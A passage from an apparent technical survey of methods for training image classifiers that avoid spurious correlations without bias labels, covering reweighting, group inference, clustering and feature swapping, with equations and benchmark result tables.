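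BiasEnsemble selects bias-aligned samples for training the biased model without using bias labels. It first trains five networks with generalised cross entropy for 1,000 of the usual 50,000 steps. A sample counts as aligned if at least three of the five assign its label a probability of 0.99 or more. The biased model is trained only on these samples and then computes weights for all samples, as in Learning from Failure.

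In Dogs & Cats, where the bias attribute is the animal's colour, BiasEnsemble raised the unbiased accuracy of Learning from Failure from 71.72% to 81.52% when 1% of the training images were bias-free. With one preliminary network instead of five, accuracy averaged 76.98% and varied much more between runs. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by showing that a bias such as gender consists of several visual cues, and that networks with different starting weights rely on different cues, such as lips or hairstyle. The filter still let through 1.4% of the bias-free images in Colored MNIST, 24% in BFFHQ and 51% in BAR.

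Kim, Hwang and colleagues, in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, also use several biased models, but to set the weights directly. Their method, LWBC, trains 30 or 40 small classifiers, each on its own small random subset of the data. Most subsets contain few bias-free samples, so most of the classifiers learn the bias, and a classifier cannot memorise a labelled sample that is missing from its subset. If a share $c$ of the committee classifies a sample correctly, the main model gives that sample the weight

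$$w = \frac{1}{c + 0.02},$$

which is about 1 when every classifier is right and 50 when none is. The main model also passes its predictions back to the committee. As a result, the committee gradually learns the bias-free samples that the main model already handles, and the weight moves to the harder ones.

For hair colour in CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 38.5% without reweighting, 64.1% with the errors of a single biased model, 81.3% with a committee and 85.5% when the main model's predictions also went back to the committee. All four versions used features from self-supervised training, in which a network learns from the images without class labels. On BAR, these features accounted for most of the improvement over Learning from Failure, which reached 48.15%. They gave 60.88% without reweighting and 62.03% with LWBC. Kim and colleagues' examples from BAR also suggest why selection can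 help among aligned images. The committee gave low weights to images of scuba divers and higher weights to images of people falling from a platform, which look more like the sports dives in the test set.

Another repair makes two biased models check each other. In peer-picking, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, both models process every batch and count as confident on a sample if they give its label a probability above a threshold. What happens next depends on whether they agree:

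- If both are confident, the sample is probably aligned, and both train on it.
- If neither is confident, the sample may be bias-free, and both skip it.
- If only one is confident, it may have memorised the sample. That model then takes a step that *increases* its loss on it, so as to forget it.

A sample's final score is one minus the probability the models assign to its label, averaged over both models and all passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues measured how well such scores rank bias-free samples ahead of aligned ones. The table gives average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and close to the share of bias-free samples for a random one.

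| How the biased model produces the score | Colored MNIST, 2% bias-free | CelebA, 1% bias-free |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Stopped early, as in Just Train Twice | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| Generalised cross entropy | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| The same, averaged over passes | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| Training only on confident samples, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Peer-picking, averaged | 98.8% | 67.6% |

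Averaging, the simplest change, accounts for most of the improvement on Colored MNIST. Bias-free samples score high early in training, but their scores later fall, so an average preserves a difference that is missing from the final model's scores. The second model adds a few more points. On CelebA, even the best ranking is much less accurate, and Zhao and colleagues' usual cut-off finds only half of the bias-free faces.

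Even when the bias-free samples have been found, the main model can memorise them as well. Zhao and colleagues gave two methods the true division of Colored MNIST into aligned and bias-free images, with 0.5% of the images bias-free. Training with fixed weights that balanced the two sets ended at 51.8% unbiased accuracy. Once the network has memorised the 300 bias-free images, they hardly affect its updates, and training on the aligned images leads it back to relying on colour.

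*Gradient alignment*, their remedy, multiplies the loss of the aligned images in each batch by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{bias-free}} (1 - p_y)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{aligned}} (1 - p_y)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 1 and 2. The sums measure how strongly each set currently pulls on the network, so when the pull of the bias-free images weakens, that of the aligned ones weakens with it. This version ended at 77.7%. With only 30 bias-free images among the 60,000, it still reached 53.9%, while plain training reached 14.1%. A few dozen correctly identified images are therefore worth a great deal, at least for a task as simple as recognising digits.

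### Training the biased model on generated images

The fixes described so far limit how much the biased model learns from bias-free samples, but the model or its preliminary networks still train on some of them. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the biased model only on synthetic images. These come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time.

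1. Train a diffusion model on the biased training set, with the class label as an input.
2. Generate 1,000 images for each class.
3. Train the biased model on the generated images only.
4. Run it on the real training images and use its errors or losses to guide the main model.

The biased model cannot memorise a real bias-free image that was never in its training set. The generated images don't all need to be biased for this to hold. The model may memorise a generated green 3 in its training set without greatly lowering its loss on a different, real green 3.

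The generated images do have to be biased enough to teach the bias and little else. Ciranni and colleagues expect this when the correlation between label and bias attribute is about 0.95 or higher, because the diffusion model then learns mainly what the typical images of each class look like. When generating, they also exaggerate the influence of the class label. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise once with the label $y$ and once without it, and the process removes

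$$\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image. The exaggeration helps but is not decisive, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.85% with $w = 0$ and 90.81% with $w = 1$.

Ciranni and colleagues use the resulting biased model in two ways. First, they use it to divide the real training images into aligned and bias-free ones, then train the main model on the resulting groups with group DRO. An image counts as bias-free if the biased model misclassifies it with a loss more than three standard deviations above the average. Second, they replace the original biased model in Learning from Failure with the new one. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, accuracy on bias-free test images for BFFHQ and average test accuracy for BAR.

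| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.60% | 60.13% | 51.85% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.00% | 62.97% | 62.98% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.80% | 62.20% | 68.53% |
| Generated images, then group DRO | 90.81% | 74.67% | 70.40% |
| Generated images, then Learning from Failure weights | 91.56% | 70.93% | 72.81% |

On Waterbirds, both versions perform about as well as group DRO with true bias labels, which reached 91.40%. The comparison between the two forms of Learning from Failure is the most informative because both use the same weighting formula. The new biased model adds between 8 and 14 points, but some of that gain may come from its different architecture and its pretraining on ImageNet rather than from avoiding memorisation.

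Ciranni and colleagues report that using the biased model's errors to separate aligned from bias-free samples was 89% accurate on Waterbirds and 96% accurate on BFFHQ. If these figures cover all training images, labeling every image as aligned would score higher, at 95% and 99.5%. The 4% error on BFFHQ would then be 768 images, but only about 96 training images are bias-free, so most of the mistakes would have to be aligned faces that the biased model got wrong. This would explain why the loss threshold helps on BFFHQ, where removing it lowered accuracy on bias-free faces from 74.67% to 71.40%. On Waterbirds, the threshold made almost no difference.

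The generated images serve only to train the biased model. The main model still learns the signal from real bias-free samples, through their weights or their group, so the method does not solve the case where there are none. It also requires a lot of computation. Training the diffusion model on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics card, even with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also expect the generated images to be worse when a dataset is very small.

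### Errors with other causes

Even a biased model that relies only on the bias will misclassify mislabelled samples. A network that follows colour predicts 7 for both a green 7 mislabelled as 3 and a real green 3, and both count as errors. If 1% of Colored MNIST's training labels were wrong, there would be 600 mislabelled images and only 300 bias-free ones, so about two thirds of this model's errors would be labelling mistakes. Just Train Twice would repeat all the misclassified images equally often.

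Learning from Failure has some protection against wrong labels, because its weight also depends on the main model. Suppose the biased model's loss is 3 on both images. Once the main model recognises shapes, its loss might be 0.1 on the correctly labelled 3, which gives a weight of 0.97, and 3 on the mislabelled 7, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weighted loss is still 1.5 for the mislabelled image and only about 0.1 for the correct one, so the mislabelled image has far more influence on training. Wrong labels may be one reason the method gained only about seven points on the two-colour CMNIST dataset discussed earlier, in which shape disagrees with a quarter of the labels.

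Methods for learning with noisy labels usually discard high-loss samples or reduce their weight. This suits the biased model, which should ignore both mislabelled and bias-free samples. Zhao and colleagues took the forgetting step in peer-picking from this research. The main model, however, needs the two kinds separated, which a biased model's loss cannot do. Separating them requires other evidence about the signal, such as a main model that already recognises shapes reasonably well or a few samples with trusted labels.

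A different selection signal is the biased model's uncertainty. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, replace the usual class probabilities with an amount of *evidence* $e_k \geq 0$ for each of the $K$ classes. The model's probability for class $k$ and its uncertainty $u$ are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1).$$

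With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and $u$ is 1. With 18 units of evidence in total, $u$ is 0.1. The training loss penalizes unnecessary evidence. A final step retrains the last layer, giving a weight of 1 to samples that the model classified correctly and a weight of $u$ to those it misclassified.

Ye and colleagues describe this as giving errors more weight in proportion to their uncertainty. But $u$ never exceeds 1, so their formula never gives an error more weight than a correctly classified sample, and it gives a confident error much less. This should protect the model against wrong labels when a prediction confidently contradicts them. It also reduces the weight of a waterbird on land that the biased model confidently classifies as a landbird, which is the kind of sample the other methods in this family try to emphasise.

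Evidential Alignment nevertheless reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA without any bias labels. Much of the Waterbirds result is probably due to the data used in the final step, in which Ye and colleagues retrain the last layer on half of the balanced validation set. That half contains more bias-free images than the whole training set, and retraining on them helps even if they aren't marked as bias-free.

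The comparison on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with race and gender as bias attributes, is fairer because every debiasing method used the same half of the validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with plain training, 60.4% with Just Train Twice and 73.6% with Evidential Alignment. Deep Feature Reweighting, the last-layer method that needs bias labels, reached 72.7%. Uncertainty weighting therefore did about as well as bias labels on this dataset, although average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%.

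### Weights that go too far or follow the wrong cue

Giving bias-free samples too much weight can teach the network a new shortcut. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain this for two-class tasks in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*. Suppose most X-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and most healthy ones from hospital B. Among the bias-free X-rays, all the pneumonia cases come from B and all the healthy ones from A. A network trained only on these could classify them perfectly by predicting pneumonia for B and healthy for A, without learning what pneumonia looks like.

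In a two-class task with balanced classes, the hospital doesn't help predict the class when aligned and bias-free samples have equal total weight. The 65% share in the earlier variation of the invented example would therefore favour the reversed rule. The risk is smaller with ten digits and ten colours, because knowing that a green image is bias-free rules out only one digit.

Luo and colleagues replace the weights with a loss that asks the main model to agree with a committee of biased models where it is right and to disagree where it is wrong. If $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the probabilities that the committee and the main model give to the correct label, the loss is

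$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \tilde p \;-\; (1-p) \log\big(\tilde p\,(1-p) + p\,(1-\tilde p)\big).$$

They prove that the main model learns the signal if the committee relies only on the bias. But in that case $p$ is 1 or 0, and for both values the loss is $-\log \tilde p$, the same as in plain training, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement over it. Any benefit must come from samples on which the committee is unsure, where the losses differ.

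A dataset may also contain more than one bias. In Multi-Color MNIST, the colour of the left half of the background matches the digit in 99% of the training images, and the colour of the right half does in 95%. Learning from Failure removed only the stronger bias, according to results that Zhao and colleagues reprint from earlier research. Its accuracy was 98.6% on test images where only the left colour was unusual, but 4.7% where only the right one was. The biased model had presumably learned the left colour, so it misclassified images with an unusual left colour, and in most of these the right colour still predicted the digit. Peer-picking with gradient alignment reached 96.1% and 89.7% on the same two groups, but only 24.3% when both colours were unusual.

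If the signal is easier to learn than the bias, the biased model learns the signal, and its errors mark samples that the main model should not emphasise. This happened on MCOLOR, where Learning from Failure did worse than plain training. The method therefore requires the user's yes-or-no judgement about the bias, which the training data cannot confirm.

The damage is smaller when the data have no bias, because the biased model's errors are mostly difficult samples, and extra training on them does little harm. On a version of Colored MNIST in which colour and digit were unrelated, Zhao and colleagues measured 97.8% accuracy with plain training, 96.8% with their own method and 95.1% with Learning from Failure. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the group DRO version of Diffusing DeBias scored 84.16%, slightly above the 83.26% from plain training.

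## Inferring hidden groups from the data

Another way to use unmarked bias-free samples is to infer the missing bias labels and pass them to group DRO or a similar method. This works only if the bias divides each class in a way that an algorithm can detect.

### Clustering the features of a plain model

A network trained to recognise hair colour in CelebA also learns something about gender, even without gender labels. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, plotted such a network's features and found that faces of the same hair colour and gender lay close together. Clustering those features might therefore recover the groups.

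GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, works this way. As Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, describe it, GEORGE clusters a plain model's features to estimate hidden subclasses, then uses the clusters as groups for robust training. Seo and colleagues' method, BPA (for "bias pseudo-attribute"), starts similarly but weights the clusters differently:

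1. Train a plain model for 100 passes through the data.
2. Divide each class into clusters by applying k-means to the model's features, with the number of clusters set to eight. K-means places a number of centres and assigns each sample to the nearest one.
3. Train a second model, giving every sample in cluster $k$ the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\bar\ell_k}{N_k},$$

where $\bar\ell_k$ is the second model's average loss on the cluster and $N_k$ is the number of samples in it. The weights change gradually as these losses change.

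Dividing by $N_k$ makes a cluster's total weight equal to its average loss. A cluster of 50 samples therefore counts as much as a cluster of 5,000 with the same average loss.

For hair colour in CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.02% with plain training, 57.44% when the weights used only the loss, 76.55% when they used only group size, and 82.54% when they used both. Group DRO with true gender labels reached 87.86%. Size probably matters more than loss because a large network soon fits the rare samples, after which their loss no longer distinguishes them. The gain on Waterbirds was smaller, from 62.39% with plain training to 71.39% with both, compared with 80.82% for group DRO.

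Seo and colleagues repeated the experiment for many other CelebA attributes that correlate with gender, and BPA did as well as group DRO on average (69.84% and 69.68%). The differences on individual attributes were sometimes large, with BPA 15 points behind for arched eyebrows and nearly 18 points ahead for wearing a necklace. Clusters can also cover several biases at once. When gender and heavy makeup were both bias attributes for hair colour, BPA reached 91.90% unbiased accuracy, and group DRO, trained on the finer groups, reached 81.09%.

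### When the clusters follow pose instead

Clustering finds the bias only if bias-free samples lie apart from the others in feature space and there are enough of them to attract a cluster centre. A rough calculation shows how these two requirements interact. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between samples and their centres. Suppose a share $p$ of a class of $N$ samples is bias-free and lies at distance $D$ from the rest. Giving these samples their own cluster lowers the total by $N p(1-p) D^2$. If the samples also vary in pose, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in another direction, cutting the class in half by pose lowers the total by about $0.64\,N\sigma^2$. With two clusters, the bias therefore wins only if

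$$p(1-p)\,D^2 > 0.64\,\sigma^2 .$$

$D$ has to be more than 3.7 times $\sigma$ when the bias-free share is 5%, and more than 11 times $\sigma$ when it is 0.5%.

Using more clusters helps, because some can capture pose while another captures the bias. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy on CelebA levelled off at about four clusters. But more clusters cannot make up for a lack of bias-free samples. When 0.5% of the images in Colored MNIST are bias-free, each digit has about 30 such images spread over nine colours, or three or four per colour. At 0% there is no rare group to find, and a later section reports how BPA performs in that case.

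This invented example shows how BPA assigns weight when its clusters follow the wrong attribute. A class of 1,000 waterbird images has 950 on water, with an average loss of 0.1, and 50 on land, with an average loss of 2. K-means splits the class into two clusters. The last column shows the share of the total weight that goes to the 50 bias-free images (those on land), which is 5% in plain training.

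| What the clusters follow | First cluster | Second cluster | Weight on bias-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 950 water | 50 land | 95% |
| Pose, unrelated to background | 760 water, 40 land | 190 water, 10 land | 5% |
| Pose, most land birds in the rarer pose | 790 water, 10 land | 160 water, 40 land | 16% |
| Pose, no land birds in the rarer pose | 750 water, 50 land | 200 water | 4% |

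In the first row, the method works as intended. The 95% weight is too high at first, but it falls towards 50% as the second model's losses on the two clusters become equal. In the second row, both clusters have an average loss of 0.195, so each gets half of the weight. Each image in the rarer pose now counts four times as much as one in the common pose, but the background predicts the class just as well as before. Group DRO would not help with these clusters either, since their losses are already equal. In the last row, the reweighting reduces the weight of the images most needed for training.

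Clusters can also correspond to a subtype, such as a rare species. If the model does badly on that species, giving it more weight helps, but doing so doesn't remove the background bias. GEORGE's results fit this distinction. On a task of separating digits 0–4 from 5–9, with few 8s in the training set, Garg and colleagues list 95.7% worst-group accuracy for GEORGE and 93.9% for plain training. On CelebA, where the hidden group reflects a bias, GEORGE reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for plain training.

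### How accurate the inferred groups are

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured both the errors in inferred groups and the harm those errors caused. They used SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which explains the model's prediction for each image by computing how much each pixel or internal feature contributed to it, and then clusters these explanations. Images on which the model relied on a watermark should form one cluster, and images on which it relied on the face should form another.

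The datasets were deliberately difficult. All except Follicles had 1,000 images for training and validation combined, with ten images in each rare group, eight of them for training. Each dataset had two versions, one with a rare group in each class and one with a rare group in only one class. Follicles, a set of microscope images, kept its natural proportions and had more than 100 images in each rare group.

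Delzer and Bender then ran four correction methods with the true group labels and with SpRAy's. Two were Deep Feature Reweighting and group DRO, here applied to an already trained model. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first estimate the direction in feature space that represents the bias. P-ClArC then removes this direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for being sensitive to it. The last four columns show how many percentage points the accuracy averaged over the groups changes when SpRAy's labels replace the true ones.

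| Task and bias attribute | Rare groups | Correct labels in the rare groups found | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 2 | 100% and 82% | 0.0 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +7.2 |
| The same | 1 | 100% | −5.1 | −0.3 | −9.0 | −2.0 |
| Smiling; watermark opacity | 2 | 20% and 58% | −3.5 | +3.3 | −1.3 | −11.7 |
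| The same | 1 | No usable groups | | | | |
| Blond hair; gender | 2 | No usable groups | | | | |
| The same | 1 | No usable groups | | | | |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 2 | 73% in one class, none usable in the other | | | | |
| The same | 1 | 82% | −4.3 | −4.0 | −5.0 | +0.7 |
| Follicle maturity; follicle size | 2 | 76% and 63% | −6.6 | −5.7 | +1.7 | −11.0 |

SpRAy put 30 images in a group that had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there, which gives the figure of 20%. Accuracy was usually much higher in the common groups, which contain nearly all the images, so an overall figure would mostly reflect accuracy in those groups.

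SpRAy's labels lowered accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and the average change over all 20 was a drop of 2.8 points. This average understates the harm because it leaves out the four dataset versions on which SpRAy gave no complete set of groups. The five gains are probably due to chance. For most of these datasets, the choice of settings depended on a validation set with only two images per rare group.

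A practitioner would probably get worse groups than these. Automatic clustering of the explanations almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after much tuning. They also knew which bias to look for. On the hair colour task, the clusters often followed the background colour instead of gender, and on the tissue images they followed a black bar that covered part of some pictures. Both are real cases of the problem in the waterbird example, although in such a small sample the background colour may itself have been a second bias.

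### Splitting the data to expose a model's bias

EIIL, which an earlier section tested on coloured digits, uses a model's predictions to split the data. It has two stages:

1. *Environment inference*: Take a reference model, usually a plainly trained one, and keep it fixed. Split the training data into two environments so that the model violates an invariance condition as strongly as possible.
2. *Invariant learning*: Keep the split fixed and train a new model on it with IRM or group DRO.

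If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's representation of an image and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the environments, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

In other words, images that look the same to the model should have the same average label in both environments. To search for the worst split, Creager and colleagues give each sample $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and adjust these probabilities to maximise

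$$\Big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i\big) \Big\rVert \quad \text{at } w = 1,$$

where $\tilde\Phi$ is the reference model and $\ell$ the loss. The gradient is large when multiplying all the model's outputs by a constant would lower its loss in that environment, which means the model is far too confident or far too cautious there.

Their Proposition 1, for two classes and a two-valued bias attribute $z$, describes what this search should find. If the reference model relies only on $z$, the split that violates the condition most is

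$$e_1 = \{\text{samples with } y = z\}, \qquad e_2 = \{\text{samples with } y \neq z\}.$$

These are exactly the bias-aligned and the bias-free samples.

The two-colour CMNIST dataset shows why this split is useful. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and shape in 75%. After the split, colour agrees with the label in all of $e_1$ and none of $e_2$. Shape still agrees 75% of the time in both, because shape and colour are independent given the label. Only shape passes the invariance test, so the second stage should learn it. The environments supplied with the dataset are less informative, since colour usually agrees with the label in both. That may be why EIIL scored 68.4% in Creager and colleagues' own test, slightly better than IRM's 65.5%.

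The calculation also shows why the reference model should rely wholly on the bias. If it relies on shape, the search separates images by whether shape agrees with the label. Shape then fails the invariance test, colour passes it, and the second stage learns the bias. EIIL fails on MCOLOR for the same reason, because colour is the signal there and the reference model relies on it. If the reference model uses both the signal and the bias, the proposition no longer guarantees the best split.

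EIIL can still work with a mixture. On Waterbirds, most bias-free images of both classes ended up in the same environment, and worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels. Creager and colleagues got better environments on this dataset from a partly trained reference model, and suspect that networks learn the background early. On a large set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, they used a faster approximation that separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, and worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. Just Train Twice divides the data in the same way but has a different second stage.

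DebiAN (debiasing alternate networks), which Li, Hoogs and Xu introduced in 2022, searches for groups throughout training, whereas EIIL splits the data only once. A second network, the discoverer, assigns each sample to one of two groups. It learns to split each class so that the classifier's average probability for the correct label differs as much as possible between the groups, and a penalty stops it from putting every sample in the same group. The classifier then trains with more weight on the group where it does worse, and training alternates between the two networks. Once the classifier relies less on one bias, the discoverer can find another. But the largest gap within a class may also be between clear and blurred pictures, or between correct and wrong labels, and without bias labels DebiAN can't distinguish these gaps from ones caused by bias.

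### Removing features that divide a class

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, find groups by a simpler rule than k-means. Their method, NSF, has four steps:

1. Compute the average features, or centre, of each class under a plain model. Put a sample in the minority if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its own.
2. Average the minority's mean and the majority's mean with equal weight, which should give the centre that the class would have without the bias.
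3. Learn one scaling factor per feature so that all samples move towards these corrected centres. Features that differ between minority and majority shrink.
4. Retrain the last layer on the scaled features, drawing equally from the majority and from the minority samples that scaling moved back to their own class.

They prove that the first step separates the groups exactly in a simple model with two classes. The signal there has size 1, the bias feature has size $B$, and a share $\rho$ of samples is bias-aligned. The condition is

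$$B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1 .$$

$B$ has to exceed only 1.05 when 95% of samples are aligned, but 1.41 when 75% are. Unlike with k-means, a rarer minority makes separation easier, because it shifts the class centre less towards itself.

The proof assumes that the signal has no noise, so only the bias can bring a sample close to the wrong centre. In real data, an unusual or mislabelled bird can end up there too. Assigning each sample to the nearest centre amounts to a simple classifier, and NSF's minority consists of that classifier's errors. NSF therefore shares some of the weaknesses of methods that select samples by their errors, and Li and colleagues expect it to be less suitable for weaker biases.

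NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 72.60% to 91.12% on Waterbirds and from 47.20% to 84.27% on CelebA. Replacing its groups with random ones gave only 73.99% on Waterbirds, so the groups mattered. However, NSF learns its scaling on the validation set, which is balanced for Waterbirds. If the class centres come from that set too, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the condition above cannot hold for any $B$, so the theorem does not explain NSF's success on Waterbirds. CelebA's validation set is not artificially balanced, so CelebA is a better test of whether NSF can find rare groups.

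### Keeping the groups in the finished model

Most methods discard the inferred groups after training. Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees (NCT) keep them, so the trained model also predicts which group an image belongs to. NCT first trains an ordinary classifier, then splits each class into an easy branch for correctly classified samples and a hard branch for the rest. It trains a separate output for each branch and may repeat the split. A new image goes to the branch with the highest output, which also determines its class.

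On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair captured 73.3% of the blond men. In a set of skin images where coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, the hard benign branch captured only 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch.

These figures show how much of a rare group ends up in a branch, but they don't show what share of the branch's images come from that group. The easy branch kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land. If the remaining 7.7% all went to the hard landbird branch, and the rates hold for the training images, that branch would contain about 270 aligned images and 150 bias-free ones.

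A formula from the paper shows why purity becomes harder to achieve as bias-free samples become rarer. For two classes, let $s$ be the bias-free share and suppose that the first classifier follows the bias except on a share $\epsilon$ of samples. The proportion of its errors that are bias-free is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,s}{(1-\epsilon)\,s + \epsilon\,(1-s)} .$$

With $\epsilon$ at 2%, this is 72% at a bias-free share of 5%, but only 20% at a share of 0.5%.

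NCT reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE. But GEORGE was ahead by two to four points on both digit datasets in the comparison. Garg and colleagues note that the routing fails when the rare group is easy to learn.

### Comparing several representations

All of these methods can go wrong if the model's feature space reflects pose or species more strongly than the bias. CHORD, a successor to NSF that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, therefore looks for groups in several feature spaces, or *views*, of the same samples. One view is the feature space of the model to be debiased. The others are the feature spaces of pretrained networks (six in the main image experiments) and a rescaled version of the model's own features that makes less prominent differences easier to see.

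CHORD splits every class in each view by NSF's nearest-centre rule, then tests every split in the feature space of the model to be debiased. It learns a scaling that reduces the difference between the two groups and keeps only the samples whose nearest centre changes from the wrong class's to their own. When it retrains the last layer, it usually gives more weight to samples that several views support. The other networks are not used after training.

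| Groups used on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the model's own features | 84.27% |
| From all views, without the weights | 86.78% |
| From all views, with the weights | 89.06% |
| Pretrained networks' splits replaced by random ones | 75.28% |

The last row is strong evidence that the pretrained networks contribute real information, since random splits did worse than using no extra views. The evidence is weaker for a single extra view. In a separate experiment that started from 82.39%, adding one random split gave 83.20% or 83.84%, depending on its size, so some of the benefit of an added view may come from the testing and weighting.

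CHORD averaged 84.49% worst-group accuracy over four image and text datasets, compared with 82.83% for Evidential Alignment and 82.01% for NSF. CHORD also finds its groups on the validation set, so its 93.11% on Waterbirds benefits from that set's artificial balance.

Several networks could all separate birds by pose, so agreement between views does not prove that a split reflects a bias. The test in the model's own feature space provides some protection against mistaking such a split for a bias, but it also prevents the other views from ever adding a bias-free sample that lies closest to its own class's centre in that space.

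CHORD's results on recordings of emotional speech suggest that it can help with more than one hidden attribute. Li and colleagues trained a single model without speaker labels and evaluated it on groups defined by sex, by race, by age in two ways, and by sex and race together. Worst-group accuracy rose under all five definitions, from 59.63% to 67.02% on average, compared with 60.63% for NSF.

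## Making bias-free samples by swapping, mixing and image translation

Weighting images or inferring their groups doesn't add new images, so a network can still memorise the few bias-free ones. Lee and colleagues measured how much the supply of bias-free images matters by separately varying the number of different bias-free images and their share of each batch.

| Bias-free images available | Part of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
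|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the dataset | 50% | 83.77% | 46.99% |
| 5% of the dataset | 1% | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| 1% of the dataset | 50% | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| 1% of the dataset | 1% | 49.91% | 23.98% |

On Colored MNIST, 2,449 different bias-free digits that appeared rarely were worth more than 491 that filled half of every batch.

The methods in this section therefore try to make more bias-free samples. To turn a yellow 3 into one, a method has to replace the yellow with another colour. It can take that colour from the few real 3s with unusual colours, or from other classes, since a training set without a single green 3 still contains thousands of green 7s. To use the other classes, however, the method must be able to identify which part of a green 7 is the bias.

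### DisEnt: swapping features within a batch

Lee and colleagues' method, which later papers call DisEnt or DFA, recombines features inside the network instead of producing images. It takes colours from other classes, but needs bias-free samples to learn which features represent colour.

1. Two encoders describe each image by two vectors, $z_i$ for the signal and $z_b$ for the bias. Each encoder has its own classifier, $C_i$ or $C_b$. Both classifiers receive both vectors, but each one's loss updates only its own encoder.
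2. The bias branch trains with generalised cross entropy, so it concentrates on the easy cue. The signal branch trains with ordinary cross entropy and the weight $W$ from Learning from Failure, which favours probable bias-free samples.
3. After 10,000 updates, the method also shuffles the bias vectors within each batch and trains both branches on the new combinations.

If $z_i$ comes from an image with label $y$ and the shuffled vector $\tilde z_b$ from an image with label $\tilde y$, the third step adds the loss

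$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = W\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C_i([z_i;\tilde z_b]),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{GCE}\big(C_b([z_i;\tilde z_b]),\,\tilde y\big).$$

When shuffling pairs the signal vector of a 3 with the bias vector of a green 7, the signal branch must predict 3 and the bias branch must predict 7. About nine in ten shuffled combinations mix two classes when there are ten equally common classes, but only half do when there are two, as in the BFFHQ face dataset.

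On Colored MNIST with a bias-free share of 1%, plain training reached 52.09% accuracy. Using the two weighted branches without shuffling raised this to 74.03%, and the full method reached 81.73%, so the branches account for about three quarters of the improvement. Shuffling from the first update gave 72.29%, slightly less than no shuffling. Lee and colleagues explain that the early vectors still mix digit and colour, so recombining them only adds noise.

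DisEnt seems to separate colour from the digit, since accuracy on the digit fell only from 76.08% to 71.40% when the bias vector came from a different image. There is little sign that it separates gender. On BFFHQ, the bias branch's predictions matched the person's gender 49.00% of the time, no better than guessing, and *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports 46.20% from its own test. DisEnt still raised accuracy on bias-free faces from 56.87% to 63.87%, but it is doubtful that swapping gender was the reason.

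Without any bias-free samples, the second step fails. Colour then predicts every label, so the weights can only favour some aligned images over others, and the signal encoder can learn colour as easily as the bias encoder can. Shuffling teaches the signal classifier to ignore the bias vector, but nothing removes yellow from the signal vector of a 3, and the classifier can predict 3 from yellow alone. The weighting also becomes less effective before bias-free samples disappear entirely. Jung and colleagues found on Corrupted CIFAR-10 that as bias-free samples became rarer, DisEnt gave them a smaller share of its total weight and its accuracy fell. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that full separation remains difficult when bias-free samples are extremely scarce.

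### BiaSwap: moving the bias from one image to another

BiaSwap, by Kim and colleagues, produces actual images, and takes the replacement bias from real bias-free samples.

1. Train a biased classifier with generalised cross entropy and give each image the score

$$s = \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - p_{\max}\,\big|,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the classifier's highest class probability. The score is near 0 for a confident correct answer and near 1 for a confident error. Images with an above-average score count as bias-free.

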